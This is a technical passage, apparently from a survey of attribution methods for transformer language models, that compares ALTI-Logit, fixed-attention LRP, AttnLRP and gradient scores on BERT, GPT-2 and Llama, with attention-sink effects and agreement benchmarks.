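| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Fixed-attention LRP has by far the highest correlation on SST, even though masking shifts attention and the method ignores such shifts. The formula for one head suggests an explanation. A fixed-attention score differs from leave-one-out mainly by $p_sf$, which is small if the head's average output is small. AttnLRP includes a steering term, but this term can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. This may happen in BERT, although the experiment does not test it.

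The researchers suggest a different mechanism. When attention scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal, and they argue that a gradient then misses the large effect of removing a word. But in a head like the one in the example, such scores make AttnLRP exaggerate the effect of steering. If 20 words each have an attention score of 10, its steering term is $\tfrac12\times10\times0.95=4.75$ times the leave-one-out effect.

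On IMDB the advantage in correlation almost disappears, at 0.26 against 0.25. The researchers think that longer texts contain more words with overlapping information. If so, leave-one-out is a poor reference there, as with "Many people". The removal scores on IMDB support this, since leave-one-out gets 3.14, less than half the score of either form of LRP. A method can therefore disagree with leave-one-out and still better predict what happens when many words are removed.

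The removal test also reverses the order on SST, where AttnLRP leads by 0.83 to 0.79. Removing the most relevant tokens first gives an average output of 0.05 for AttnLRP and 0.22 for fixed-attention LRP, so AttnLRP is better at finding the words that matter most. Removing the least relevant first gives 0.88 and 1.00, so fixed-attention LRP is better at finding the words that don't matter. On IMDB, fixed-attention LRP leads by 6.75 to 6.36, but there the researchers removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save time, so this result reflects how well the methods rank regions of a review more than single words.

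### Which layers make the difference

The researchers then kept AttnLRP in most of BERT's 12 layers and held the attention weights constant in the others. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out depends mainly on the later layers:

| Layers with fixed attention | SST, correlation | IMDB, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
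| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Fixing the attention weights in layers 7 to 12 gives a slightly higher correlation on SST than fixing them in all layers. Fixing only layer 10 raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer, while fixing only layer 1 or layer 12 changes nothing.

The researchers conclude that the softmax rule does most harm in the middle and later layers. That is a fair summary of the SST results, but it doesn't fit IMDB well. On IMDB, the best results come from holding attention constant in the first seven to nine layers. Holding it constant in only the last two worsens the correlation, from 0.25 to 0.20, but improves the removal score, from 6.36 to 6.67.

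On SST, the removal score is 0.98 when attention is fixed in every layer except the first, and drops to 0.79 when it is fixed in the first layer too. That drop of 0.19, from changing the rule in one layer, is almost five times AttnLRP's 0.04 lead over fixed-attention LRP, so the lead is weak evidence for AttnLRP.

The ablation also changes two things at once. Holding the weights constant in a layer removes the relevance that would have passed through the softmax and doubles the relevance that passes through the value vectors. The doubling changes the balance between what a position gets from other words and what it already had in the residual stream. The improvement on SST could come from either change. Sending half the relevance through the value vectors and discarding the other half would help separate the two effects.

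### How far the results carry

The BERT evidence comes from one fine-tuned classifier per dataset. Neither model predicts the next word, and BERT reads in both directions, so the result may not hold for GPT-2 or Llama. On the agreement benchmark of Arras and colleagues, which LRP variant does better depends on the model family. Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, as the researchers acknowledge.

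The researchers also rescaled every set of scores to sum to one, which may have distorted the correlations. Dividing by a positive sum leaves a correlation unchanged, but dividing by a negative sum reverses its sign. Fixed-attention scores sum to the logit apart from biases, while AttnLRP's sum also depends on what the softmax absorbs. If some of the sums were negative, the average correlations would understate how well a method agrees with leave-one-out.

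The comparison did not include ALTI-Logit. A good result for fixed-attention LRP on BERT doesn't show that ALTI-Logit would also do well, because ALTI's single share per word can change the scores as much as the treatment of attention does.

### An experiment that would separate steering from content

Removal and masking both change a word's content and its steering together, so neither can show which of the two a method has captured. A direct test would change them separately. It would use two prompts that differ in one word, where both words have the same number of tokens, such as "report" and "reports". It would first run the model on both prompts and store all the attention weights. Running the changed prompt with the original prompt's weights would then give the effect of the word's content, and running the original prompt with the changed prompt's weights would give the effect of its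 steering.

In the example with a and b, we can do this by setting the value of a, its attention score, or both, to zero:

| | Value of a kept | Value of a set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.5 | 1 |
| Weights with the score of a set to zero | 3 | 2 |

The content of a contributes $2.5-1=1.5$, which is its fixed-attention score. Its steering contributes $2.5-3=-0.5$, because it draws attention away from b, which has a higher value. Changing both lowers the output by 0.5, although the separate effects add up to 1. The difference of −0.5 is an interaction, which arises because attention weights multiply values. A method that gives one number per token can't report all three quantities, so a method that matches one of them well may match another poorly.

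In a full transformer, fixed-attention LRP should follow the content effect and AttnLRP should follow the total effect. The most useful prompts for testing this would be those with strong steering, such as the sentences about Mary and John. If AttnLRP predicts the total effect better on these prompts, passing relevance to queries and keys adds information. If fixed-attention LRP predicts it better, AttnLRP's rules lose more information than they add, even where steering matters.

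A small model trained on artificial data would allow a cleaner version of this test. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* offers a possible template. It simulated time series with known causal links between earlier and later measurements, trained transformers to forecast them, and checked whether AttnLRP relevance recovered the true causes. Because it averaged absolute relevance over many samples, it tested whether a measurement matters, but not the sign of its effect or whether it acts by supplying content or by steering attention. For language, a model could be trained to read a list followed by a colour, such as "red 3, blue 7, blue", and answer with that colour's number. The final "blue" would select the answer, and the 7 would supply it. The run with swapped attention weights would still be necessary, because the trained model might not solve the task as its designer intended.

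## Credit that does not reach the words: MLP blocks, first tokens and positions

Credit for part of a logit can go to an MLP block, the marker that opens every text, a position or a bias term instead of a word in the prompt. Someone who looks only at the word scores will miss that part or mistake it for the effect of a word.

### MLP blocks at the last position

ALTI-Logit traces attention's additions to the logit back to the words, but not those of the MLP blocks. Let $t$ be the position from which the model predicts the next token, and let $R_s$ be the score of word $s$, including what the last word's embedding adds directly. Leaving out biases, the full sum that Arras and colleagues give is

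$$\text{logit}_w=\sum_s R_s+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^l_t\cdot U_w .$$

The terms of the second sum are not attributed to any word. ALTI-Logit is the only method Arras and colleagues compared that stops at the MLP blocks. LRP and gradient-based methods propagate attribution through those blocks to the embeddings.

The untraced terms come only from the last position. An MLP block at the position of "report" changes the vector there, and later attention blocks take the changed vector as input, so the MLP's effect is included in the attention updates. ALTI-Logit divides those updates among the words as if the MLP had not changed each word's share of the vector. An MLP can't bring in a new word, because its input comes from only one position, but it can amplify one word's share and suppress another's.

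A constructed example shows how much the last position can hide. Suppose a one-layer model has to choose between "has" and "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". Attention brings evidence about number to the last position: 4 units for the singular from "report" and −1 from "Impressionists", so 3 in total. Each unit adds 0.1 to the logit difference directly. A single MLP neuron outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and each unit of its output adds 0.9. If nothing else contributes, then

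$$f=0.1\times3+0.9\times3=3 .$$

| | "report" | "Impressionists" | MLP block | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Fixed-attention LRP | 4 | −1 | passed on | 3 |
| Drop in $f$ without the word's evidence | 3.1 | −1 | | |

LRP passes the neuron's 2.7 back in the ratio 4 to −1, which adds 3.6 to "report" and −0.9 to "Impressionists". Gradient×Input gives the same scores here if we count only the content that attention moves, because the neuron's slope is 1. ALTI-Logit's 0.4 correctly measures what attention wrote into the logit directly from "report", but it is almost eight times too small as a measure of how much "report" mattered. If the direct effect were 0 instead of 0.1 per unit, ALTI-Logit would give both words a score of 0, even though the neuron would still add 2.7 because of "report".

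Ferrando and colleagues looked inside these MLP terms and found that real models have neurons of this kind. If neuron $i$ has activation $h_i$, and $r_i$ is the row of the second MLP matrix that it multiplies, the neuron adds

$$h_i\;r_i\cdot(U_w-U_{w'})$$

to the logit difference between $w$ and a foil $w'$. The dot product is the same for every prompt, so only the activation responds to the words. Averaged over sets of grammatical sentence pairs, a small number of neurons consistently favoured the correct form. Neuron 383 raises singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that", so that "William described this" continues with "movie" and not "movies". (The text of the paper places it in layer 10 and a caption in layer 11, perhaps because one of them counts from 0.) Neuron 3038 favours plural nouns after "these" or "those". Neuron 2187, in layer 12, favours the singular verb when the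 subject is singular, and it did so on two separate agreement datasets.

After "William described this", the deciding word is the last one, so a reader can easily guess what the neuron responded to. This is harder for neuron 2187, because the subject is usually several words back and attention must first have brought information about it to the last position. ALTI-Logit then credits the neuron's addition to the MLP block and not to the subject, so the untraced share can contain the very grammatical information a user is looking for. In the example above, the word scores account for a tenth of the logit difference. The untraced share varies with the prompt, so the MLP terms belong next to the word scores in any ALTI-Logit explanation.

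### High scores for the first token

Llama models put a special token at the beginning of every text. It has no meaning of its own, but Arras and colleagues found that on Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both this token and the subject of the verb. AttnLRP's heatmaps were sparser and centred on the subject.

The evidence for this contrast is five heatmaps. Arras and colleagues chose the five sentences with the largest logit differences in their benchmark, and in all of them the subject comes directly before the verb, which makes them easy cases. They are also odd, since every sentence in the benchmark should have an attractor between subject and verb. The parser may have picked a different subject from the one in the original dataset. Regardless, five such sentences are weak evidence about the rest of the 28,600.

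Studies of attention provide independent evidence that first tokens are unusual. Attention heads direct much of their attention to them, a pattern called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much attention the last of 4,096 tokens paid to the first. In all but the two lowest layers, the average over 256 sequences often exceeded half. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so the pattern depends little on the text's content. In GPT2-XL, the figures were 77% and 70%.

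A decoder reads only backwards, so the vector at the first position depends on nothing but the first token. If that token is always the same marker, its vectors are identical for every prompt, in every layer. What it adds to the logit directly in one layer is then

$$u_1=\sum_h\alpha^h_{t,1}\,c^h ,$$

where $c^h$ is a fixed number for each head, apart from the divisor of the final normalisation. The words of the prompt can change this amount only by changing how much attention the marker gets.

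On one reading, ALTI-Logit's score for the marker measures a real bias. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the content sinks supply is nearly identical across positions and inputs, so it works like a constant added to attention's output. It also reports that the sink disappeared when researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value for its heads to attend to. If $c^h$ raises the logit of "has" relative to that of "have", the marker does contribute to the difference between them, and a method that divides the logit has to assign that contribution somewhere.

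This reading holds only if $c^h$ is large, and there is evidence that it often isn't. Gu and colleagues found that value vectors at the first token of LLaMA3-8B are much smaller than elsewhere. They conclude that the sink stores surplus attention and contributes little content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker has the smallest value vector in their example, so attending to it lets the head add almost nothing. This need not hold for every head, since a sink with a large value vector can dominate the output of attention at many positions (*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026).

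On the other reading, the high score is an artefact of ALTI's mixing matrix. The vector at the first position consists entirely of the first token, so the matrix can assign credit to that token but can never take it away again. Suppose every later position draws 5% of its vector from the first position in each layer. The marker's share after $l$ layers is then

$$1-0.95^{\,l}.$$

In Llama-3.2-1B, the marker's share of the vector at the subject's position reaches 54% by the input to the last of the 16 layers, so ALTI-Logit credits the marker with more than half of what that position adds to the logit. Small value vectors keep each layer's share small, but the shares accumulate across layers.

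Two simple tests could distinguish between the readings. The first is to check the marker's score in the Logit explanation, which uses the same updates without the mixing matrix. If the score is high there as well, the marker's direct additions are large. The second is to compare the sign of the score across predictions. A constant preference for singular verbs should give the marker a positive score when the model predicts a singular verb and a negative one when it predicts a plural. Positive scores in both cases would point to the mixing matrix, because it gives the marker a part of every update and most updates support the prediction.

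Removing the first token does great damage, but this third piece of evidence doesn't support the first reading. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change disturbed the vectors at other positions far more when the opening marker was missing. They argue that the sink protects deep models from mixing their tokens too much. That protection comes from the marker's effect on attention weights, which ALTI-Logit holds constant. Suppose a head gives the marker a weight of 0.8 and reads a value of 0 from it, while the other words have an average value of 2.5. The head outputs 0.5 with the marker and 2.5 without it, so the marker's leave-one-out score is −2, while its fixed-attention score is 0. A large leave-one-out effect therefore can't justify a large ALTI-Logit score.

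The marker also cannot hold a summary of the prompt in a decoder that opens every text with the same marker, because its vector is fixed before the model reads anything else. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that the sink in models that also process images encodes global information and shapes what they write. Any such information in this decoder's marker could only be general.

*ADAG* (2026), which traces the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to input tokens, ran into the same problem: most of the attribution in later layers went to the opening marker. Its researchers suspected that the attention sink was the cause and left the marker out of their input profiles. That is reasonable for ranking words, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the total attribution.

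When a prompt has no opening marker, the sink usually falls on its first word. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, after one particular layer, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes this to normalisation, which suppresses everything in the vector except a few very large entries. If GPT-2 behaves this way on "A report about the Impressionists", a high score for "A" may describe a vector that would be almost the same if the sentence began with "The". The simpler explanation is that the score is high because "A" is singular. Replacing the first word with a neutral one would help to decide between the two explanations.

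Gradient norms could have a similar problem. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports that gradients inside attention blocks spike at the first token, mainly through its key and value. These are gradients of the training loss, not of one logit with respect to the embeddings, so the finding is only a reason to check the first token in a gradient heatmap.

### Relevance for positions

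A transformer needs information about the order of its tokens as well as their identity. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the word's embedding. Llama rotates every query and key by angles that depend on the position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between two tokens. *Revisiting LRP* argues that LRP for transformers has ignored both kinds of positional encoding and so lost their relevance.

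For learned position vectors the argument is sound. If $E_i$ is the word's embedding and $P_i$ the position vector, the first layer receives $z_i=E_i+P_i$, and the epsilon rule divides the relevance of each entry between the two:

$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon}.$$

Suppose the word contributes 3 to an entry and the position contributes 1. If the entry's relevance is 2, the word gets 1.5 and the position 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by $E_i$ alone loses that 0.5, while multiplying it by $z_i$ credits it to the word. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, positions accounted for 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance. ALTI-Logit doesn't separate the word from the position either, so its score for "report" in GPT-2 includes any contribution from being the second token.

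The argument is weaker for Llama's rotations. A rotation is a linear operation that is the same for every prompt, so LRP passes relevance through it without loss. *Revisiting LRP* bases its case for such encodings on a model with two tokens, in which attention depends only on distance and every value vector equals the same bias. Existing rules then give both tokens zero, which the paper treats as unfaithful. But its calculation leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights sum to one and the output is always the bias, regardless of the words or their positions, so zero is the right score for both.

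The rule for rotations builds on AttnLRP. In each layer it takes half of the relevance that has reached a rotated query or key and assigns it to the position. The other half continues towards the embeddings. Fixed-attention LRP sends nothing to queries and keys, so it has nothing for this rule to divide. The final score of a token adds up only the positive entries:

$$R_i=\sum_d\max\big(0,R(E_i)_d\big)+\sum_k\sum_d\max\big(0,R(P_{i,k})_d\big),$$

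where $k$ runs over the layers. A token with entries of 3 and −2 therefore scores 3 and not 1. The scores no longer sum to the logit, although conservation was a main argument for the method, and no word can get a negative score for opposing the prediction.

*Revisiting LRP* tested the method by restoring tokens to an emptied text in order of relevance. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

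| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Words and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Tiny-Llama, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The gains are smallest for Tiny-Llama and for next-word prediction, at 0.003 each. A second measure, the squared error in the model's output along the way, improved by about 3% on next-word prediction and by 14.5% for Llama 2 on film reviews. For Tiny-Llama, the paper reports that this error improved by 51% with the scores from positions alone and by 39% with the combined method.

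Some of the gain comes from how the method adds up its scores. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, the result for Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. A comparison that isolates the value of positions would need to sum AttnLRP's scores the same way, dropping the negative entries.

Relevance assigned to positions alone does almost as well as relevance assigned to words, but it isn't purely about position, because it is half of the relevance that reached the queries and keys, which depend on the words. The halving rule also gives the rotation half regardless of what the rotation does, so even a rotation by an angle of zero, which leaves the query unchanged, would get as much relevance as the query itself. The method also keeps this relevance at the position where attention used it, while AttnLRP passes it further back to all the words mixed into that position. This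 difference alone might explain the improvement.

### Relevance that stays in the biases

In LRP, biases and stabilisers absorb part of the relevance, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) also notes. A bias inside an MLP neuron can change the word scores considerably. Suppose the neuron in the earlier example adds a bias to the 3 units of evidence before its threshold, and we rescale its output so that it still contributes 2.7. The model gives the same logit difference of 3 in each case:

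| Bias of the neuron | "report" | "Impressionists" | Bias | Drop in $f$ without "report" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | −0.55 | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| −2 | 11.2 | −2.8 | −5.4 | 3.1 |

With a bias of 3, half of the neuron's relevance stays in the bias. With a bias of −2, the neuron needs more than 2 units of evidence before it responds. The bias then has negative relevance, and the words' scores increase to offset it. "Report" scores 11.2, more than three times the effect of removing its evidence. Following relevance through an MLP block therefore avoids ALTI-Logit's omission but can greatly exaggerate a word's effect. A large negative share for the biases is a warning sign of this exaggeration.

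GPT-2 has biases in its linear layers and a learned shift in its normalisation. Llama has neither, so its fixed-attention LRP scores sum to the logit, apart from the stabiliser's effect. Llama's opening marker can partly act as a bias, but it is a token, so its relevance appears in the heatmap next to the words.

The part of the logit that reaches no token is harder to interpret with AttnLRP. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) notes that the leftover term in AttnLRP's linear approximations contains both the bias and the approximation error. Even in a model without biases, the token scores may not add up to the logit because of the softmax rule, and we can't tell from the size of the gap alone how much of it is error.

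## How the methods score when the deciding word is known

ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP each performed best in the paper that introduced it, but neither paper tested the other method. In February 2025, Arras and colleagues ran the first direct comparison, which also included fixed-attention LRP and two gradient-based scores. Two of the five researchers on that comparison had also worked on AttnLRP. Their benchmark improves on an earlier one by Ferrando and colleagues. Both benchmarks use a grammatical rule to mark the word that should decide the prediction. A method does well if it gives that word a high score, even though the model may have used a different word.

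### The 2023 test

Ferrando and colleagues tested six decoders: three sizes of GPT-2, an OPT model with 125 million parameters, and BLOOM models with 560 million and 1.1 billion. Many of their prompts came from nine sets of BLiMP sentence pairs. In "Tammy was observing that man", the deciding word is "that", because the foil is "men". In "Gerald is hated by the teachers", it is "hated", because the foil is "pie", which can't hate anyone. They also used Wikipedia sentences where a verb must agree with its subject, and indirect-object sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the rule marks the name the model should repeat as the deciding word.

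For each prompt, the tokens are sorted from highest score to lowest, and the result is one divided by the rank of the marked word. First place counts 1, second place 0.5 and third place 0.33. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all prompts. A high MRR is easier to reach on short prompts. With three tokens, a random order averages 0.61. The dot product of scores and labels was left out because it favours gradient norms, which are never negative.

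The table gives MRR on GPT-2 Small for some of the data. "Distance" is the average number of tokens from the deciding word to the prediction, and "Logit" is the explanation computed without ALTI's mixing matrix.

| Data | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Leave-one-out | Gradient norm | Gradient×Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("that man") | 1 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
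| The same with an adjective ("that smooth horse") | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Number of a reflexive ("Eva approached herself") | 3.2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| "Even Danielle also", not "ever" | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Passive verb ("hated by the teachers") | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
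| Indirect object | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Over all nine BLiMP sets, ALTI-Logit averages 0.74, the Logit explanation 0.73, leave-one-out 0.63 and the gradient norm 0.55. Gradient×Input averages 0.48, which is worse than a random order (0.51). Ferrando and colleagues concluded that their two methods aligned consistently better with the linguistic evidence than the older ones. This holds for the averages, but the gradient norm was clearly the best method on passive verbs and on "even", where ALTI-Logit did worse than chance. In GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit improved to 0.71 on "even", still below the gradient norm's 0.82.

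They also concluded that tracing how words mix helps when the deciding word is far from the prediction. The table supports this only in part. The Logit explanation scores higher when a determiner is one or two tokens away, and ALTI-Logit scores higher on reflexives and on verbs after a distracting noun. But both score perfectly on indirect objects, which are about 15 tokens away. The heads that move names read them mostly from their original position, so there may be little mixing to trace. Much of the remaining support came from the Wikipedia sentences, where average distances were 8 to 16 tokens and ALTI-Logit scored between 0.57 and 0.64 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.45 to 0.57 for the Logit explanation.

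### Wrong labels in the agreement data

Arras and colleagues found that the labels for those Wikipedia sentences mistakenly marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. In a sentence that begins "The editor thinks that the keys to the cabinet", the label marks "editor", although "keys" determines whether "is" or "are" comes next. A method that correctly credits "keys" therefore loses points.

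When a parser identifies the subject, ALTI-Logit's MRR on GPT-2 Small is 0.81 instead of about 0.60. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, but they also removed unsuitable sentences and scored only correct predictions, which may have contributed.

ALTI-Logit's results are better after the correction than in its original paper, but the correction weakens the claim about distant evidence. A first subject usually comes early in the sentence, so the wrong labels favour any method that gives early words too much credit. ALTI's mixing matrix may do this, because shares of early tokens accumulate over the layers. In some sentences, the reported distance was also measured to the wrong word. Arras and colleagues did not test the Logit explanation, so we don't know how much of ALTI-Logit's advantage over it remains on the corrected data.

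### The 2025 benchmark

Arras and colleagues started with 29,985 lowercase Wikipedia sentences. They removed 46 whose singular and plural verb forms were identical, 1,005 in which the parser found no ordinary subject for the verb, and 148 in which it did not recognise a present-tense verb. Two thirds of the remaining 28,786 had a plural verb. They excluded a few hundred more for each model, mostly because its tokenizer split one of the verb forms into several tokens.

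Each sentence in the data is described as having at least one distracting noun between subject and verb, but half of the GPT-2 prompts have 8 tokens or fewer, and the shortest have two. A two-token prompt can't contain a subject, a linking word and a distractor, so at least some of the prompts are easier than intended.

The models were BERT-base and BERT-large, GPT-2 Small and XL, and Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They chose the correct verb form in 92% to 97% of sentences, and the results include only the sentences they got right. Every method explained the logit difference between the two verb forms. For the gradient norm, the researchers tried both the L1 and the squared L2 version and reported the better one.

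They used four metrics. MRR is computed as in the 2023 test, using the best-ranked token if the subject has several. The pointing game score is the share of sentences in which a subject token is among the two highest-scored tokens. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. Per-token accuracy counts a score as correct if it is positive for a subject token, or zero or negative for any other token.

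Suppose a method explains "is" after "the key to the cabinets" by giving the words scores of 1, 3, −1, 0 and 2, in order. "Key" has the highest score, so the reciprocal rank is 1 and the result is a success in the pointing game. The positive scores add up to 6 and "key" has 3 of that, so the mass accuracy is 0.5. The first "the" and "cabinets" wrongly get positive scores, so the per-token accuracy is 0.6.

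These are the MRR results. ALTI-Logit has none for BERT because the researchers did not adapt it to that architecture.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| Fixed-attention LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
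| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit is clearly best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. On BERT-base, the gradient norm is slightly ahead of AttnLRP, though they tie at 0.775 in the pointing game. AttnLRP leads on BERT-large. Gradient×Input is no better than chance on GPT-2 Small and not much better on Llama. This fits the earlier finding that normalisation breaks the link between Gradient×Input and the logit, although the method beats chance on BERT. With more than 26,000 correct predictions per model, the standard error of each MRR is at most about 0.003, so sampling noise can't explain gaps of 0.1 or more.

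Scores from different model families are not directly comparable. BERT's random baseline is only 0.149, so a gradient-norm score of 0.718 is more impressive on BERT than on GPT-2. BERT's inputs average 30 tokens, compared with 11 for GPT-2 and Llama. The simpler explanation for the longer inputs is that BERT also receives the words after the verb, though Arras and colleagues think its tokenizer is the reason.

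### Rank, mass and sign

The other metrics mostly agree with MRR about which method is best on each family, with one exception on GPT-2.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, top two | GPT-2 Small, mass | GPT-2 Small, sign | Llama-1B, top two | Llama-1B, mass | Llama-1B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 | 0.342 | 0.330 | 0.690 | 0.288 | 0.359 |
| Fixed-attention LRP | 0.738 | 0.367 | 0.445 | 0.690 | 0.221 | 0.244 |
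| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.318 | 0.408 | 0.884 | 0.387 | 0.382 |
| Gradient norm | 0.592 | 0.255 | 0.153 | 0.283 | 0.151 | 0.127 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.565 | 0.365 | 0.183 | 0.512 |
| Random | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.501 | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.501 |

On GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit ranks the subject first more reliably than fixed-attention LRP does, but LRP places a larger share of its positive relevance on the subject (0.367 against 0.342). On GPT-2 XL, the shares are nearly equal, at 0.407 for LRP and 0.402 for ALTI-Logit.

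A likely reason is that ALTI's shares have no sign. In the earlier example with "The key to the cabinets always", both methods ranked "key" first. But ALTI-Logit put 60% of its positive relevance on "key", while fixed-attention LRP put all of it there, because the calculation leaves out its negative score for "cabinets". The sign column is consistent with this explanation on GPT-2, where LRP gives fewer of the other words a positive score. On Llama, however, LRP gives more of them a positive score than ALTI-Logit does and has lower mass accuracy, so being able to produce negative scores doesn't ensure that LRP gives them to the right words.

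The highest mass accuracy for any method and model is only 0.407. Even with the best method, someone who reads a heatmap as shares of the logit difference will see more than half of the positive relevance outside the subject. Some of that relevance may be correct, since a determiner such as "these" also indicates the verb's number.

Per-token accuracy is nearly useless for ranking the methods. Gradient×Input scores highest on every model, but its scores are close to a coin toss. The paper's text names the plain gradient as the best method, but its table shows Gradient×Input. The gradient norm is positive for nearly every token, so it gets only the subject tokens right, and its 0.153 on GPT-2 is the subject's average share of the tokens. A method that gave every token a score of zero would get all the other tokens right and reach about 0.847, higher than any method tested. Arras and colleagues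 also conclude that the metric's assumption about signs is inadequate.

### Why the order changes between GPT-2 and Llama

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family when the architectures are so similar. The benchmark has only two models from each family, so it can't isolate any one difference between them. The explanations below are hypotheses, and the published numbers are evidence against some of them.

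We can fairly safely rule out tokenizers as the cause of the score changes between GPT-2 and Llama. Prompts average 11 tokens for both, and the subject is a single token in 85% of the GPT-2 sentences and 89% of the Llama sentences. The random baseline falls by only 0.03 from GPT-2 to Llama, whereas ALTI-Logit falls by 0.19 between the smaller models. Slightly longer prompts also can't explain why AttnLRP improves by 0.18.

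The type of normalisation is also a weak explanation. Llama's RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, as GPT-2's LayerNorm does, but ALTI-Logit and both forms of LRP treat the divisor as constant in both. A different normalisation could still change ALTI's distances between vectors or the size of the gradients. Depth doesn't seem to explain why the gradient norm scores lower on Llama-3.2-1B. It scores 0.55 on both GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers), but 0.37 on Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers).

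Llama's gated MLPs are a more plausible explanation for the gap between the two LRP variants. In Achtibat and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, AttnLRP's rule for gates improved the scores about as much as its rules for attention did. AttnLRP would lack that advantage on GPT-2, which has no gates. But BERT has no gates either, and AttnLRP still beats fixed-attention LRP on both BERT models. Running AttnLRP on Llama with the gates held constant would show how much of the gap they explain.

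AttnLRP beats fixed-attention LRP on BERT and Llama and loses only on GPT-2. The BERT result suggests that GPT-2 may be the exception. BERT inputs normally begin and end with special markers, and Llama inputs normally begin with one, while a GPT-2 prompt usually begins with its first word. These markers often act as attention sinks, drawing attention away from the words, which can lower a head's output. When that output supports the prediction, AttnLRP can give the marker a negative score for lowering it, whereas fixed-attention methods score only the marker's content.

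The pointing game and MRR together contain a clue. On Llama-3.2-1B, fixed-attention LRP has a subject token among the top two in 69% of sentences, but its MRR is only 0.533. If the subject came first in $p_1$ of the sentences and second in $p_2$, then

$$p_1+p_2=0.690,\qquad p_1+\tfrac12p_2\le0.533 ,$$

so $p_2$ is at least 31%. The same calculation, with third place as the best possible rank for the remaining sentences, gives at most 24% for fixed-attention LRP on GPT-2 Small and at most 22% for AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B. Under fixed-attention LRP, then, some other token takes first place from the subject unusually often on Llama. The opening marker could well be that token. It seems to take part in the ranking, since it appears in the heatmaps and the shortest Llama prompts have one token more than the shortest GPT-2 prompts. For ALTI-Logit the range is 13% to 34%, which is too wide to tell.

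This hypothesis can be tested without computing new attributions, by removing the marker from the existing rankings and recomputing MRR. If ALTI-Logit and fixed-attention LRP then came close to AttnLRP on Llama, much of the reversal would come from how the benchmark treats one meaningless token. A further test would put a marker in front of every GPT-2 prompt and check whether AttnLRP improves relative to the other two methods.

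The models may also solve the task differently, with GPT-2 relying more on the content of the subject and Llama more on words that steer attention. Or Arras and colleagues may have made an error in writing their own Llama version of ALTI-Logit. Checking that the word scores, MLP terms and biases sum to the logit would catch some errors, but it could miss one in the mixing matrix if the matrix's rows still summed to one.

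### Larger models and other tests

No one appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on larger models. Later work offers partial evidence on AttnLRP and gradients, but hardly any on ALTI-Logit.

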